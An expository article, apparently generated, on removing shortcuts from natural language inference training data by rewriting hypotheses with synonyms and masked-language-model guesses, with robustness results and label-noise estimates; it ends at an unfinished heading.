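# Rewriting training sentences to remove shortcuts in natural language inference: synonyms, masked words, paraphrases and swaps

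## Natural language inference, its shortcuts and how rewrites are tested

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," because the dogs may not be puppies and may not be chasing a stick.

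Researchers treat natural language inference as a test of language understanding because solving it fully would require handling word meaning, grammar, quantity, time and a fair amount of common sense. Models score well on the standard datasets, but partly by using shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in a dataset without the reasoning the task requires. Many papers call these dataset biases or annotation artifacts. For example, a model that has learned the rule "a negation word means contradiction" will do well on test pairs from the same dataset and worse wherever the rule fails.

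One remedy that takes little effort is data augmentation, which adds automatically made examples to the training set. For NLI, a program can make these by rewriting existing examples. It can replace words in the hypothesis, paraphrase the hypothesis, or swap it with the premise. Many of these rewrites are called label-preserving, but that is an assumption. If a rewrite changes the meaning enough to change the correct label, the training set gains a mislabeled example. The share of mislabeled examples among the rewritten pairs is the method's label noise.

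### Where the training pairs come from

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The example about dogs comes from its instructions to workers. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read the caption of a photo without seeing the photo, then wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure for MultiNLI but drew the premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The training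 pairs cover only five of the genres, so the evaluation pairs are split into a matched set (the same five) and a mismatched set (the other five).

Every worker had to write a sentence for each label, so the three labels are about equally common and random guessing is right about a third of the time. In both projects, four other workers relabelled a sample of the pairs. The majority of the five votes matched the author's intended label for 91.2 percent of the SNLI sample and 92.6 percent of the MultiNLI sample. For MultiNLI, workers relabelled pairs only from the development and test sets, so the training pairs keep their authors' labels. Presumably about 7 percent of those labels would not win a majority vote, so rewriting starts from data that contain some noise.

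Both datasets are old but still in use. In 2024, *Lost in Inference*, a study of NLI as a test for large language models, took some of its pairs from the two development sets.

### Hypothesis-only cues

Workers who have to write a false caption quickly often use a negation. For example, one SNLI premise describes a man doing tricks on a skateboard, and the hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks." *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) lists this pair among those that a classifier labelled correctly without the premise. The hypothesis-only shortcut consists of such cues, which reveal the label from the hypothesis alone.

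In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced many of the cues to the workers' habits. Like the negations, "sleeping" is associated with contradiction, because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Generic words such as "animal" and "instrument" are associated with entailment, since the easiest true caption to write is a vaguer version of the original. Modifiers such as "tall" and clauses that add a purpose or a cause are associated with neutral. Some of this may stem from the instructions, where the sample entailment about the dogs contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence ends in a purpose clause.

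Researchers measure how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels in total by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier over words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a recurrent neural network. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used the smaller "base" version of RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model.

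| Classifier given only the hypothesis | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label, as a floor | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa-base (Liu and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 60.4% |

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label about two in three SNLI pairs correctly. Accuracy is lower on MultiNLI, whose sentences are more varied, but it rises with stronger classifiers, which suggests that the cues go beyond single conspicuous words. Some of the accuracy above the baseline may be legitimate because, as Poliak and colleagues concede, a classifier with some knowledge of the world may fairly judge certain hypotheses implausible without reading the premise. Their classifier did better than always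 guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets they tested. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people were asked to write hypotheses.

A model may not use a cue that is present in the data, and the evidence on whether NLI models do is mixed. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard pairs, which it did not. The best of three full NLI models of the time scored 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on the shortcut, although the hard pairs may also be hard for other reasons. But Belinkov and colleagues found that the predictions of InferSent, a full NLI model, were much less closely associated with individual words like "sleeping" and "nobody" than the true labels were.

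### Word overlap and HANS

A model that uses the word-overlap shortcut answers "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. This gives the wrong answer for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." The hypothesis repeats every content word but reverses who paid whom.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MultiNLI training examples that support or go against the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They found 2,158 that support it and 261 that go against it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could fit these examples by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

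Ordinary test sets share this imbalance, so McCoy and colleagues built one without it. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) consists of sentence pairs generated from templates, in three groups. In the first group, the hypothesis merely reuses words from the premise, as in the doctor and actor example. In the second, it copies an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced." In the third, it copies a complete grammatical unit. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept." Each group has five templates for which the shortcut gives the right answer and five for which it fails. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a prediction of contradiction or neutral counts as non-entailment.

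A model that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50 percent on HANS. BERT, the strongest of the four models in the 2019 experiment, was nearly perfect on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT was right on 39 percent of one type of overlap example (premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor") and on 0 percent of those that swap subject and object. A total score in the fifties therefore reflects a model that answers "entailment" almost every time, rather than one that is guessing.

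### Sentence length

Sentence length is a weaker cue. People tend to add information when they write a neutral hypothesis and leave some out when they write an entailed one. In the dogs example, the entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", has four words, and the neutral one about the puppies and the stick has eight. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. The pattern is less marked in MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier only on the lengths of the two sentences, and it reached 41.3 percent accuracy on the mismatched set, 6.1 points above always choosing the most frequent label.

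### The z-statistic

How strongly must a word lean towards one label before it counts as a cue? The share of that label among the hypotheses that contain the word is not enough to go by, because a rare word can look lopsided by accident. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a standard test from statistics that takes the count into account:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

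Here n is the number of examples that contain the feature, p is the share of those examples that have a given label, and p0 is the expected share if the feature carried no information, which is 1/3 when there are three labels. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z measures how far p is from p0 in multiples of that size.

Suppose a word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 60 of them in pairs labeled contradiction. The numerator is 0.600 − 0.333 = 0.267 and the denominator is the square root of 0.222/100, or 0.047, so z is about 5.7. With the same share, z would be an unremarkable 1.8 for 10 hypotheses and 17.9 for 1,000.

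The right significance threshold depends on the number of features tested, because a few words among thousands will deviate strongly by chance. In 2023, *CKBP v2* applied the formula to a dataset of commonsense statements and divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 3,852 words tested (the Bonferroni correction). This gives a z threshold of about 4.7 in a two-sided test, which the word in the example would exceed.

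Gardner and colleagues ran the test on every token in SNLI and found a very large number of deviations from an even split. The test can be run on features other than words. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, also computed z for sentence length, word overlap and the output of a hypothesis-only model. In SNLI, "sleeping" in the hypothesis has a z of 92.9 for contradiction, and "nobody" has a z of 68.4. Word overlap above 80 percent has a z of 123.3 for entailment, and the hypothesis-only model's prediction has a z above 420 for each label.

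These figures put very different shortcuts on one scale, but z does not measure how reliable a cue is. In the tally of Belinkov and colleagues, "nobody" marked a contradiction every time and "sleeping" 88 percent of the time, yet "sleeping" has the higher z because it is more common.

### The seven-part robustness suite

A rewrite might weaken one shortcut and strengthen another, and a single test such as HANS would not reveal this. Liu and colleagues therefore assembled a seven-part suite from tests that they or other researchers had already published. The last column gives the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, after training on MultiNLI.

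| Part | What it tests | Construction | Pairs | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | Hypothesis-only cues | The hard SNLI test pairs of Gururangan and colleagues | 3,200 | 72.2 |
| PI-SP | Hypothesis-only cues | MultiNLI pairs whose telltale phrases all point to a wrong label | 370 | 73.9 |
| HANS (code IS-SD) | Word overlap | The template sentences of McCoy and colleagues | 30,000 | 63.8 |
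| IS-CS | Reliance on single words in either sentence | Pairs whose words lead a simple word-based classifier strongly towards a wrong label | 650 | 65.4 |
| LI-LI | Knowledge of synonyms, antonyms and broader or narrower terms | Sentences with very few words changed | 9,900 | 85.6 |
| LI-TS | Consistency when the sentences change places | MultiNLI mismatched pairs in reverse order | 9,800 | 82.6 |
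| ST | Distraction and noise | Four stress tests: word overlap, negation, length mismatch, misspelling | about 60,000 | 63.5 |

The telltale phrases in PI-SP come from *HypoNLI*, an earlier paper by the same group (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). They searched the training hypotheses for phrases of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur at least 50 times and appear mostly with one label. For example, 85.2 percent of the hypotheses that contain "video games" are contradictions. For the MultiNLI test, they kept only phrases that appeared with one label more than 70 percent of the time, and they counted a pair as hard only if every such phrase in its hypothesis was associated with a wrong label.

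LI-TS swaps the two sentences in a pair and checks only whether the model's answer is "contradiction" or something else. If one sentence rules out another, the second also rules out the first, so a contradiction remains a contradiction in reverse order. An entailed or neutral pair may change its label when swapped, but it cannot become a contradiction.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues generated the stress tests automatically in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). A typical test appends a clause that is always true, such as "and true is true", to the hypothesis. This changes the proportion of words the two sentences share but not the correct label. BERT-base scores 82.2 on the length-mismatch test and 63.5 on the four tests together, so most of its weakness is on the other three. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* noted in 2020 that a model may score low on a stress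 test because it cannot handle the phenomenon or because its training data lacked examples of it. Further training on part of the stress test can show which cause applies.

The suite average gives all seven parts equal weight, which matters when results differ by a point or less. PI-SP has only about 370 pairs, so at an accuracy near 74 percent its sampling error is over two points. PI-CD's pairs come from SNLI's photo captions, which are absent from MultiNLI, so the score of a model trained on MultiNLI partly reflects its unfamiliarity with captions. When Liu and colleagues added SNLI's ordinary training pairs to RoBERTa-base's training set, the PI-CD score rose from 76.6 to 82.8 without any measure against shortcuts.

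### One experiment for four rewrites

Liu and colleagues tested four rewrites in the same way. The first replaces words in the hypothesis with synonyms. The second replaces them with words predicted by a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from their context. The third paraphrases the hypothesis by back-translation, translating it into another language and back. The fourth, the text swap, exchanges the premise and the hypothesis. For each rewrite, they generated as many new pairs as MultiNLI has training pairs, added them to the originals and trained BERT-base on the doubled set. They trained the model three times from different random starting points and reported the median result.

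The baseline is the same model trained on MultiNLI alone. It scores 72.4 on the suite average and 83.5 on MultiNLI's own mismatched development set. It also averages 58.0 on four general NLI tests, which show whether a rewrite that helps on adversarial tests harms the model elsewhere. These are RTE, a long-running series of entailment challenges (75.4); SICK, a set of rule-modified sentences (54.2); SciTail, which draws on school science questions (66.1); and a diagnostic set of difficult phenomena (36.2). The diagnostic score is a correlation coefficient rather than an accuracy, so the 58.0 average is useful for comparing models but means little by itself.

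Doubling every training set makes the four rewrites comparable with each other. The comparison with the baseline is less fair, because the baseline trains on half as many pairs. A small gain over the baseline might come from the extra training rather than the content of the rewrites. The experiment has no control to separate the two, such as a training set doubled with plain copies.

The larger worry is that the differences between rewrites could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues later trained BERT-base on MultiNLI five times and tested it on the same suite. It averaged 71.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs. It scored 53.5 on HANS, compared with 63.8 for Liu and colleagues, and 69.2 on the stress tests, compared with 63.5. The two groups used nominally the same model and data, yet their HANS scores differ by about ten points, while none of the four rewrites moved the suite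 average by more than 1.2 points. The choice of model had a bigger effect than rewriting. In the 2020 results, BERT-large averaged 75.7 and RoBERTa-base 77.8, both without rewriting.

### Checking the labels of rewritten pairs

To estimate the label noise, Liu and colleagues drew 50 pairs from each method's output, shuffled the 200 pairs together and had three annotators label them without knowing which method had produced each pair. They took the majority vote as the correct label. It matched the assigned label for 82.0 to 92.9 percent of pairs, depending on the method. The highest rate was about the same as the 92.6 percent that Williams and colleagues had measured for MultiNLI's original labels.

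With samples of only 50, the standard error at these rates is around four or five points, and even the gap between the best and the worst method is not statistically significant by conventional standards. Two of the four figures, 88.1 and 92.9 percent, cannot result from 50 judgements. Both fit a total of 42 (37 and 39 correct), so perhaps some pairs were excluded because the three annotators gave three different labels.

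The second check was automatic and could cover far more pairs. The group labelled the rewritten pairs with its best NLI model, an ensemble of three RoBERTa-large models trained on four merged datasets, and counted how often the model's label matched the assigned one. The group reports no match rate for the text swap, where a RoBERTa-large ensemble had supplied the labels for the pairs that were not contradictions. For the other three methods, the match rate is a rough guide. The ensemble is right on 90.6 percent of MultiNLI's mismatched pairs, so some disagreements will be its own mistakes. Its training data also included MultiNLI, so it may have learned the shortcuts that the rewrites are meant to remove.

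## Replacing words with synonyms

Synonym replacement automatically changes words in the hypothesis and leaves the premise and label unchanged. If a model associates "sleeping" with contradiction, replacing that word in some of the contradictions could weaken the association. It might also weaken the word-overlap shortcut, since an entailed hypothesis with "sofa" where the premise has "couch" shares fewer words with the premise. In a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, synonym replacement lowered scores on the tests for both shortcuts, although they had suggested that more varied wording could weaken both.

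### The 2020 recipe

The program takes the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the hypothesis and uses NLTK, a Python toolkit, to look up their synonyms in WordNet. This database groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each meaning. The program then checks each candidate by comparing the original word and its immediate neighbours (up to three words in total) with the same window after the replacement.

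For the comparison, the program uses GloVe vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. It combines the vectors of the words in the window into one vector by taking the largest value at each of the 300 positions. It accepts the synonym if the cosine similarity between the window's vectors before and after the replacement is above 0. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

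For example, the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." WordNet lists "sofa" as a synonym of "couch". The window changes from "a couch" to "a sofa", and the similarity is high, so the program accepts the replacement. The new hypothesis still contradicts the premise, so the copied label is correct.

One SNLI premise describes a man in a red bicycle helmet talking on a cellphone, and it entails "A man talks on a cellphone." WordNet lists "sing" as a synonym for "talk" in the sense of giving away secrets. Replacing the verb and matching its ending gives the hypothesis "A man sings on a cellphone." The premise does not entail this new hypothesis, but the training pair keeps the label entailment.

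The similarity check is unlikely to stop this, because a threshold of 0 rejects almost nothing. The two windows share their neighbouring words, and taking the largest of three values makes most entries positive, so the vectors point in roughly the same direction whatever the new word is. If the entries were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine similarity would be about 0.8 for two windows with two of three words in common, and about 0.56 for two windows with none in common. Real GloVe entries are not independent draws, but they would have to be very different for the similarity to fall below 0.

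The recipe also misses negation words, the best-known cue. "Not" and "never" are adverbs, so the program leaves them in place, and each appears a second time with the same label. "Nobody" is a pronoun, but some part-of-speech taggers treat it as a noun. In that case, the synonyms from WordNet are "nonentity" and "cipher".

### Wrong senses and wrong labels

A synonym from a dictionary can have the wrong sense for the sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines programs that replace words in a text until a classifier makes a mistake. One of them, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense applies, so it might turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". In attacks on a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic, only 20.2 percent of PWWS's 26,600 replacements matched the sense of the original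 word, and 75.4 percent belonged to a different sense.

The rate for ordinary augmentation is probably lower. An attack selects replacements that fool the classifier, which may favour odd ones, and NLTK will sometimes assign the wrong sense to an original word. But the 2020 recipe has no step for choosing the sense, so it can make the same error.

A stricter similarity threshold would not help much. When Chiang and Lee tested how well word-vector similarity separates synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong one, it scored 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity between whole sentences was no better, since replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. They advise identifying the word's sense first and using only synonyms for that sense. Even then, a synonym may not suit its sentence. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym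 Substitution* (2025) tested suitability directly by showing people a sentence and asking them to choose the best substitute.

A synonym for the wrong sense of a word does not always make the label wrong. A slightly garbled contradicting hypothesis will often still conflict with the premise, and a garbled neutral hypothesis is usually still unsupported. This may be why the annotators working for Liu and colleagues agreed with the assigned label for 82.0 percent of the synonym pairs, even though the method was crude. Entailment labels are more likely to become wrong, because the premise has to support every part of the hypothesis.

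That was still the lowest rate of the four rewrites. In the automatic check, the model ensemble's predictions matched 76.9 percent of the labels, compared with 90.6 percent for MultiNLI's own mismatched pairs. The human check covered a sample of only 50, but if its rate held for all 392,702 copies, about 71,000 would have the wrong label.

### Results on the robustness suite

After training on the doubled set, BERT-base scored lower on four of the seven parts and slightly higher on three.

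| Test | MultiNLI alone | With synonym copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD (hypothesis-only cues) | 72.2 | 69.8 | −2.4 |
| PI-SP (hypothesis-only cues) | 73.9 | 72.0 | −1.9 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 62.4 | −1.4 |
| IS-CS (single words) | 65.4 | 65.8 | +0.4 |
| LI-LI (word meaning) | 85.6 | 85.2 | −0.4 |
| LI-TS (swapped sentences) | 82.6 | 82.8 | +0.2 |
| ST (stress tests) | 63.5 | 64.3 | +0.8 |
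| Suite average | 72.4 | 71.8 | −0.6 |
| Average of four general tests | 58.0 | 57.4 | −0.6 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 83.5 | 83.5 | 0 |

Most of these changes are too small to interpret, with the possible exception of the 2.4-point fall on PI-CD. That test set has about 3,200 pairs, so the sampling error of a single score is around 0.8 points. The fall is probably too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs alone, but it could still be due to variation between training runs. The score on PI-SP fell by a similar amount, but that set is much smaller, so its fall is weaker evidence. There is no sign that synonyms weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut.

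The drop on HANS is small compared with the ten-point gap between two groups' baselines, and there was little reason to expect a gain. To unlearn the word-overlap shortcut, a model needs training pairs that have high overlap but are not labeled entailment, and replacing words in the hypothesis can only reduce the overlap.

The lack of improvement on LI-LI is more surprising, because synonyms are part of what it tests. Much of LI-LI comes from the test set in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018), where each hypothesis is a premise from SNLI's training set with a single word or short phrase changed. Of the 8,193 pairs, 894 replace a word with a synonym, as in "happy" and "joyful". Three models of the time, none with access to a dictionary, already got 86.1 to 99.7 percent of these right, so a lack of synonyms in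 the training data was not the main problem. Glockner and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting the high word overlap rather than recognising the synonyms.

The difficult pairs were contradictions between closely related words, such as "fifth" and "16th". One model's accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2 percent for words with moderately similar GloVe vectors to 20.2 percent for words with nearly identical vectors. Synonym copies do not address this weakness, and mislabeled copies could make it worse by teaching the model that a change of meaning preserves entailment.

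Liu and colleagues explain the losses as a trade-off, in which a model becomes more robust to one bias but does worse elsewhere. This explanation does not fit synonym replacement well, since no test improved by even one point. Label noise seems a simpler explanation for at least some of the losses. But it cannot have been very damaging, because accuracy on MultiNLI itself did not change.

### WordNet, paraphrase tables and word vectors on SNLI

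A later experiment appears more favourable. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, rewrote SNLI hypotheses in five ways with nlpaug, a Python augmentation library. Two methods replaced words with synonyms, one using WordNet and the other using the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a large collection of automatically extracted paraphrases. A third replaced words with their neighbours in word2vec, an older set of word vectors. The fourth replaced random characters, and the fifth chose new words using tf-idf, a statistic based on how often a word occurs and in how many texts.

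Nguyen added each set of rewrites to the original training data and trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with about 14 million parameters, once on full pairs and once on the hypotheses alone. The goal was to raise the accuracy of the model trained on full pairs and lower that of the hypothesis-only model.

| Added rewrites | Full model | Hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.32 | 69.37 |
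| Random characters | 88.74 | 69.29 |
| word2vec neighbours | 88.62 | 68.23 |
| PPDB synonyms | 88.98 | 69.59 |
| WordNet synonyms | 88.84 | 69.24 |
| tf-idf replacements | 88.56 | 68.81 |

The abstract reports an accuracy gain of up to 0.66 points and a bias reduction of up to 1.14, but these results come from different synonym sources. PPDB synonyms produced the best full model but slightly raised hypothesis-only accuracy. Neighbours from word2vec lowered hypothesis-only accuracy the most but improved the full model by only 0.30. WordNet, the source closest to the 2020 method, lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by a negligible 0.13.

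The gains in the full model probably have little to do with synonyms. Random character changes added 0.42 points, nearly as much as the 0.52 from WordNet synonyms. Every model trained for about 12,800 steps, so extra training does not explain the gains either. But the SNLI test set has just under 10,000 pairs, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Nguyen also reports only one score per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

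Even taken at face value, the fall of 1.14 points suggests that word2vec neighbours removed only a small part of the shortcut. The hypothesis-only model started about 35 points above always guessing the most common label, and it kept roughly 97 percent of that advantage. Some of the fall may also be chance, because it is the best of five attempts and the sampling error of a hypothesis-only score is nearly half a point.

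A larger fall would still be hard to interpret. The test hypotheses keep their cues, and a hypothesis-only model may just learn those cues less well if the rewritten training data are noisier. Neighbours in a vector space are also often not synonyms. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of words in a version of GloVe that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. On average, WordNet listed only about one of the 30 as a synonym in any sense of the word. The word2vec vectors were not adjusted this way, so some of those replacements may well have made the labels wrong.

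The full model may not rely on the cues that a separate hypothesis-only model uses. Nguyen did not check this with a test such as PI-CD, and the PI-CD score got worse with the 2020 synonym recipe.

Nguyen's own analysis suggests targeting words that help predict the label. When "sitting" was the main verb of a hypothesis, the label was contradiction 54.5 percent of the time. When "people" was the subject, it was entailment 41.9 percent of the time. But the augmentation chose words at random, which Nguyen acknowledges as a limitation.

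### Training a model to tolerate synonyms

Training on reworded copies does help with a different problem, which is that an NLI model may change its answer when someone rewords the hypothesis slightly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) trained two small pre-BERT models on SNLI and attacked them with a program that searches for combinations of word replacements that cause a mistake. The program could replace each word in the hypothesis with one of up to eight neighbours, taken from adjusted word vectors, as long as the new sentence was not much less likely than the old one according to a language model.

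Adding four randomly reworded copies of each training pair raised the two models' scores under attack from 40.5 and 40.3 percent to 68.5 and 70.8 percent. The gain is far larger than any in the 2020 suite, but it does not show that the models relied less on shortcuts. A model that treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction can pass the test by treating "slumbering" the same way.

The protection was also incomplete, because a few random copies cannot cover every combination of replacements. The researchers compared augmentation with a training method that calculates the worst effect any allowed combination could have. They could prove that models trained with this method would answer over 72 percent of the test pairs correctly under every combination, compared with at most 7.7 percent for models trained with augmentation. They also considered treating neighbouring words as identical, but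 meanings soon drift when neighbours are linked to their own neighbours. This put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group, which included both "good" and "terrible".

### Test sets with replaced words

Researchers also use synonyms to test models, and poor labels are a problem there too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024), Sanwal used NLTK and WordNet to replace verbs, adverbs and adjectives in SNLI hypotheses, then reviewed the results for grammar and coherence. Sanwal tested only ELECTRA-small, although the title refers to large language models. The model's accuracy fell from 89.9 percent on SNLI to 72.5 percent on the rewritten pairs. After further training on similar rewrites, it reached 85.5 percent, though the paper's introduction gives 87.5.

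Sanwal details three of the model's mistakes, and in two of them the model seems to be right. One is the cellphone example again, with "A man babbles on a cellphone." Sanwal keeps the label entailment, but the model's answer of neutral is reasonable, since talking is not necessarily babbling. In another, the premise describes a woman painting, and "The woman is sewing" becomes "The woman is a tailor." Sanwal keeps the label contradiction, but a tailor can paint, so neutral is again the better answer. In the third, the label is sound but the sentence is ungrammatical: "A woman in a tartan shirt grin on a crowded sidewalk." If these examples are typical, much of the 17-point drop comes from errors in the test, and part of the recovery after further training may come from learning to reproduce them.

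The term "contrast set" may also mislead here, because contrast sets normally make small changes that alter the correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which introduced the term, researchers familiar with each dataset, often its original authors, wrote the altered examples. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, tested ELECTRA-small on an automatically generated contrast set for SNLI, and accuracy fell from 89.8 to 74.9 percent. The drop is similar to Sanwal's, but Petrov's model missed changes that altered the correct label, whereas a synonym test is meant to catch a model changing its answer when the correct label stays the same.

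Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, replace words with much less risk of changing the label. They replace a word that occurs in both sentences with the same new word in each. The new word need not be a synonym, because the relation between the sentences usually stays the same when both change together. Masked language models suggest the replacements, and filters discard those that are less probable in context than the original word. In a final check by hand, 91 percent of the sampled SNLI variants and at least 98 percent of the MultiNLI variants were good.

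Models labelled individual variants about as accurately as the originals, but they were inconsistent across variants of the same pair. Accuracy fell significantly when a model had to label at least 60 percent of a pair's variants correctly to get credit for the pair. It fell particularly sharply for the two large language models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, both small by current standards. Zgreabăn and colleagues deliberately kept the shortcuts so that their absence could not explain a model's failures. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 57 percent accuracy on the SNLI variants and 51 percent on the MultiNLI variants, against 33 percent for random guessing. Even careful word replacement with reliable labels can therefore leave many of the shortcuts in place.

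Evidence on larger models comes mostly from other tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 large language models on MMLU (exam questions), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and AMEGA (medical guidelines) after replacing words with synonyms. On each benchmark, scores fell significantly for nearly every model. Larger models tended to lose more on MMLU and less on the other two, so increasing model size does not reliably solve the problem.

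High accuracy after a rewrite can also be misleading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on language-understanding benchmarks, including NLI, after changes as drastic as deleting every noun or shuffling the words. Most of the models kept much of their accuracy, and the only exception was a model that reasons before answering. The strongest evidence came from 368 new test items, so exposure to the benchmarks in training does not explain the result. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the remaining words contain enough shortcuts to answer many of the questions.

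## Replacing words with a masked language model's guesses

WordNet lists "sing" as a synonym for "talk" regardless of context. A masked language model uses the surrounding words to predict a replacement, so it is less likely to pick the wrong sense. The survey *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as an advantage over replacements taken from word vectors. But the predicted word can fit the sentence without meaning the same as the original.

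### The 2020 recipe

Liu and colleagues used a program that hides a random 30 percent of the content words in the hypothesis. BERT-large, the larger standard version of BERT, then ranks candidates for each gap. The program excludes the original word and picks one of the top 100 candidates at random, each with the same chance regardless of rank. The premise and the label stay the same.

Suppose the premise "The room was cheap but cold" is paired with the hypothesis "The room was cold" and labeled entailment. If the program hides "cold", plausible guesses include "small" and "warm". "The room was small" is neutral and "The room was warm" is a contradiction, but either would enter the training set labeled entailment. Opposites are a particular risk because words like "warm" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, and BERT guesses from context alone. Liu and colleagues do not mention giving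 BERT the premise, and no step in their method gives it the label.

Even so, the labels were more reliable than with synonyms. They matched the annotators' judgments 88.1 percent of the time and the model ensemble's predictions 83.5 percent of the time, each more than six points higher. Most hypotheses are short, so a typical copy differs from the original by only a word or two, and many changes leave the label correct. For example, "The pets are sitting on a bench" contradicts the premise about running dogs, as does "The pets are sitting on a couch".

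| Test | MultiNLI alone | With masked-model copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD (hypothesis-only cues) | 72.2 | 71.0 | −1.2 |
| PI-SP (hypothesis-only cues) | 73.9 | 72.8 | −1.1 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 64.4 | +0.6 |
| IS-CS (single words) | 65.4 | 65.9 | +0.5 |
| LI-LI (word meaning) | 85.6 | 85.6 | 0 |
| LI-TS (swapped sentences) | 82.6 | 83.3 | +0.7 |
| ST (stress tests) | 63.5 | 64.9 | +1.4 |
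| Suite average | 72.4 | 72.6 | +0.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 58.0 | 57.7 | −0.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 83.5 | 83.6 | +0.1 |

The suite average barely changed. The model scored higher on all seven parts than the one trained on synonym copies, as one would expect if label noise caused some of the damage from those copies. Scores on both tests of hypothesis-only cues still got worse, although the drop on PI-SP was only about four pairs.

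Random replacement should not weaken these cues much. In SNLI, 88 percent of the hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions. If the program copied every pair and hid 30 percent of the content words in the copies, about 70 percent of the copied hypotheses with "sleeping" would keep the word, and 88 percent of those would still be contradictions. The doubled dataset would then have 1.7 times as many examples of the cue, and the cue would be just as reliable. Its z-statistic, which measures how far the labels depart from an even split, would rise by a factor of √1.7, from 92.9 to about 121. Some guesses would put "sleeping" into new hypotheses with other labels, but with 100 candidates for each gap, this would probably happen too rarely to matter.

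The recipe also leaves function words unchanged, including "not" and "never". Function words seem to hold much of the information that a model taking shortcuts uses. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words from their new test items, large language models kept more of their accuracy on items that imitated MultiNLI's style than on items without cues. That advantage disappeared when the function words were deleted too.

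### Changing the label along with the word

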